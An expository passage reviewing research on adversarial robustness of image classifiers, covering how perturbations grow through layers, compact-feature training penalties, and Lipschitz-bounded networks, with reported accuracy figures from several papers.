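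Stretch also accumulates from layer to layer. If each of ten layers lengthens a change by half, the change ends up about 58 times as long. Su and colleagues found signs of this build-up in their ordinarily trained networks. In the early layers, the features of altered images were as tightly clustered as those of unaltered ones. A simple classifier that chose the nearest class average in an early layer got about 40 per cent of the altered images right, while the complete network got none right. The attack targeted the complete network, so the 40 per cent figure does not measure the simple classifier's robust accuracy, but it does indicate that the perturbations were still fairly harmless at that depth and became effective later.

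A network can also be fragile without any stretch if its features preserve too little of the difference between classes. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) assume that the classes are well separated in the input and that the classifier uses a few numbers computed from the input to decide. They argue that such a classifier can withstand random noise but not a deliberately chosen change.

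Suppose, for example, that h is a projection that keeps 10 perpendicular directions out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image and discards the rest. It never lengthens a change, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. If the difference between two images has no special relation to the ten directions, it typically keeps only √(10/3072) of its length, or about 6 per cent. A change made only in those ten directions keeps its full length, so an attacker needs a change only about 1/18 as long as half the distance between the images. Random noise shrinks as much as the difference does, so it remains mostly harmless.

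Whether compression causes the fragility depends on what it discards, though Yi and colleagues call the fragility unavoidable. The classifier that separated dark pictures from bright ones used only the average brightness, yet it was as robust as any classifier could be, because the average kept the whole difference between the closest dark and bright pictures.

### Training for compact features

Several research groups have tried to make networks more robust by adding compactness to the training objective. The centre loss, an early example, adds a penalty of ½‖h(x) − μ_y‖² to the ordinary loss, where μ_y is the centre of the image's class. This centre moves as the features change. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this approach forces a compromise between making classes tight and keeping them far apart. They fix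 the centres in advance, equally spaced on a sphere, and train with the penalty alone.

Densely packed features were meant to give the network enough examples around each point to learn robustly. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each attack refines its perturbation in small steps, and the attacks on networks with fixed centres optimise the penalty itself.

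| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack with 10 steps | Attack with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Centre loss | 92.8% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Fixed centres | 92.7% | 36.0% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial | 83.7% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial with fixed centres | 83.0% | 54.8% | 53.5% |

The centre loss brought almost no improvement. Fixed centres looked much better, with 48.7 per cent accuracy against a ten-step attack that aimed for a particular wrong class. But when the attack was given 50 steps, their accuracy fell to 26.6 per cent, while that of adversarial training fell by less than a percentage point. The fixed centres seem to have made errors harder to find as well as rarer.

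We can use the inequality to estimate the stretch that remained. Pang and colleagues placed the ten centres 10 units from the origin, so any two are 14.9 apart and the margin at a centre is 7.5. An attack designed to find small changes to the image needed an average L2 length of only 0.17. If an image's features start at the centre of its class, the network must stretch a change of that length at least 44-fold for the features to cross the boundary. With the same centres and adversarial training, the average length was 0.85, which requires only a 9-fold stretch.

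*Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution* (Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2017) uses "compact" in the mathematical sense of closed and bounded. One of its methods rescales every last-layer feature vector to the same length, which puts the features on a sphere. Another, compact convolution, applies a similar rescaling to the input of every layer. Ranjan and colleagues reason that features confined to a bounded space cannot move far when the image changes. But the class points lie on the same sphere, so the features can still move from any class to any other.

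Their mathematical argument has a related gap. They show that rescaling a feature vector shrinks the effect of a perturbation on a linear score, but it also shrinks the original image's score by the same factor. If the last layer has no constant terms, rescaling never changes which class has the highest score. The sphere can therefore affect the network's predictions only by changing what the network learns.

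The results depend heavily on the attack. Under a single-step attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 14.3 per cent for the ordinary network, 63.7 per cent for the network with features on a sphere, and 69.7 per cent for the one with compact convolution. A stronger attack, with no limit on the length of the change, succeeded on 94.3 per cent of images with the sphere and 99.95 per cent with compact convolution. The average length needed rose from 0.28 for the ordinary network to 0.72 with the sphere, but only to 0.35 with compact convolution. On ImageNet, where the single-step attack changed each value by one brightness step, Ranjan and colleagues used these two methods to raise accuracy from 10.1 per cent to at most 13.9 per cent.

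*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) describes a training penalty applied at several depths of the network. The penalty pulls features towards a learned centre for their class and away from the other centres, and pushes the centres apart. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a single-step attack with changes of up to 0.03 from 21.4 to 67.7 per cent, but accuracy under a ten-step attack was 27.2 per cent. When the penalty was applied only to the layer before the classifier, accuracy under the ten-step attack was 13.6 per cent.

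Mustafa and colleagues state the right condition, proposing that a classifier is robust if the gap between samples of different classes exceeds twice the distance that an allowed perturbation can move the features. Their penalty enlarges the gap but contains no term for this distance, which can remain large even as the gap grows, as with the fixed centres.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) add such a term in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*. Their local penalty is the distance between an image's features and those of its altered copy, which is the middle part of the inequality. A global penalty brings images of the same class together and moves different classes apart. They use both penalties to supplement adversarial training.

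On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.325, adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of 88.1 per cent. Adding the local penalty raised this to 91.4 per cent, and adding both penalties raised it to 94.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Bui and colleagues also added penalties to smooth the classifier's output. Robust accuracy rose from 33.1 to 37.7 per cent for a small network, but only from 44.1 to 44.7 per cent for a larger one. When the attack targeted every wrong class in turn, the larger network's gain shrank to 0.2 percentage points.

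All these accuracies come from the papers that proposed the methods, and they are upper limits because a better attack can only lower them. Even so, the large gains without adversarial training appear mainly under weak attacks, and the gains from adding a method to adversarial training are mostly small.

### Limiting the stretch

A more direct approach is to build a network that cannot amplify changes to its input. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and this product was huge for AlexNet. The product is at most 1 if no weight matrix increases the length of a vector and no activation function increases the difference between two inputs. Rectified linear units satisfy the second condition. Papyan and colleagues cite Parseval networks, an early method of this type that keeps layers close to length-preserving during training. It improved both robustness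 and accuracy.

Such a network provides a guarantee for each image without any attack. Suppose the map from pixels to the list of class scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the highest score leads the next by g. A change of length ε moves the whole list by at most ε, so it alters the difference between two scores by at most √2 ε. The answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

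$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A lead of 0.2 is enough for a tolerance of 0.14. The drawback is that the network cannot increase the distance between classes. If two images are one unit apart, their scores are at most one unit apart, so the network has to preserve the differences that distinguish the classes while it shrinks the others.

Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. It reduces how far the features move around the training images in the directions that its own attack finds. It leaves the network free to amplify changes elsewhere, but it does better in tests. On CIFAR-10, the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues kept about 74 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.7 per cent for Prach and Lampert's Lipschitz-bounded networks. Those networks also faced smaller changes, at most about a twelfth as long as 8/255 allows. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 61.7 per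 cent is proven for every possible attack within that smaller limit, while the 74 per cent was measured only against known attacks.

The inequality also helps to explain why Prach and Lampert's networks were much less robust on test images than on training images. The limit on the networks' stretch applied equally to both, but the margin did not carry over. On many test images, the correct class had too small a lead over the others, or no lead at all.
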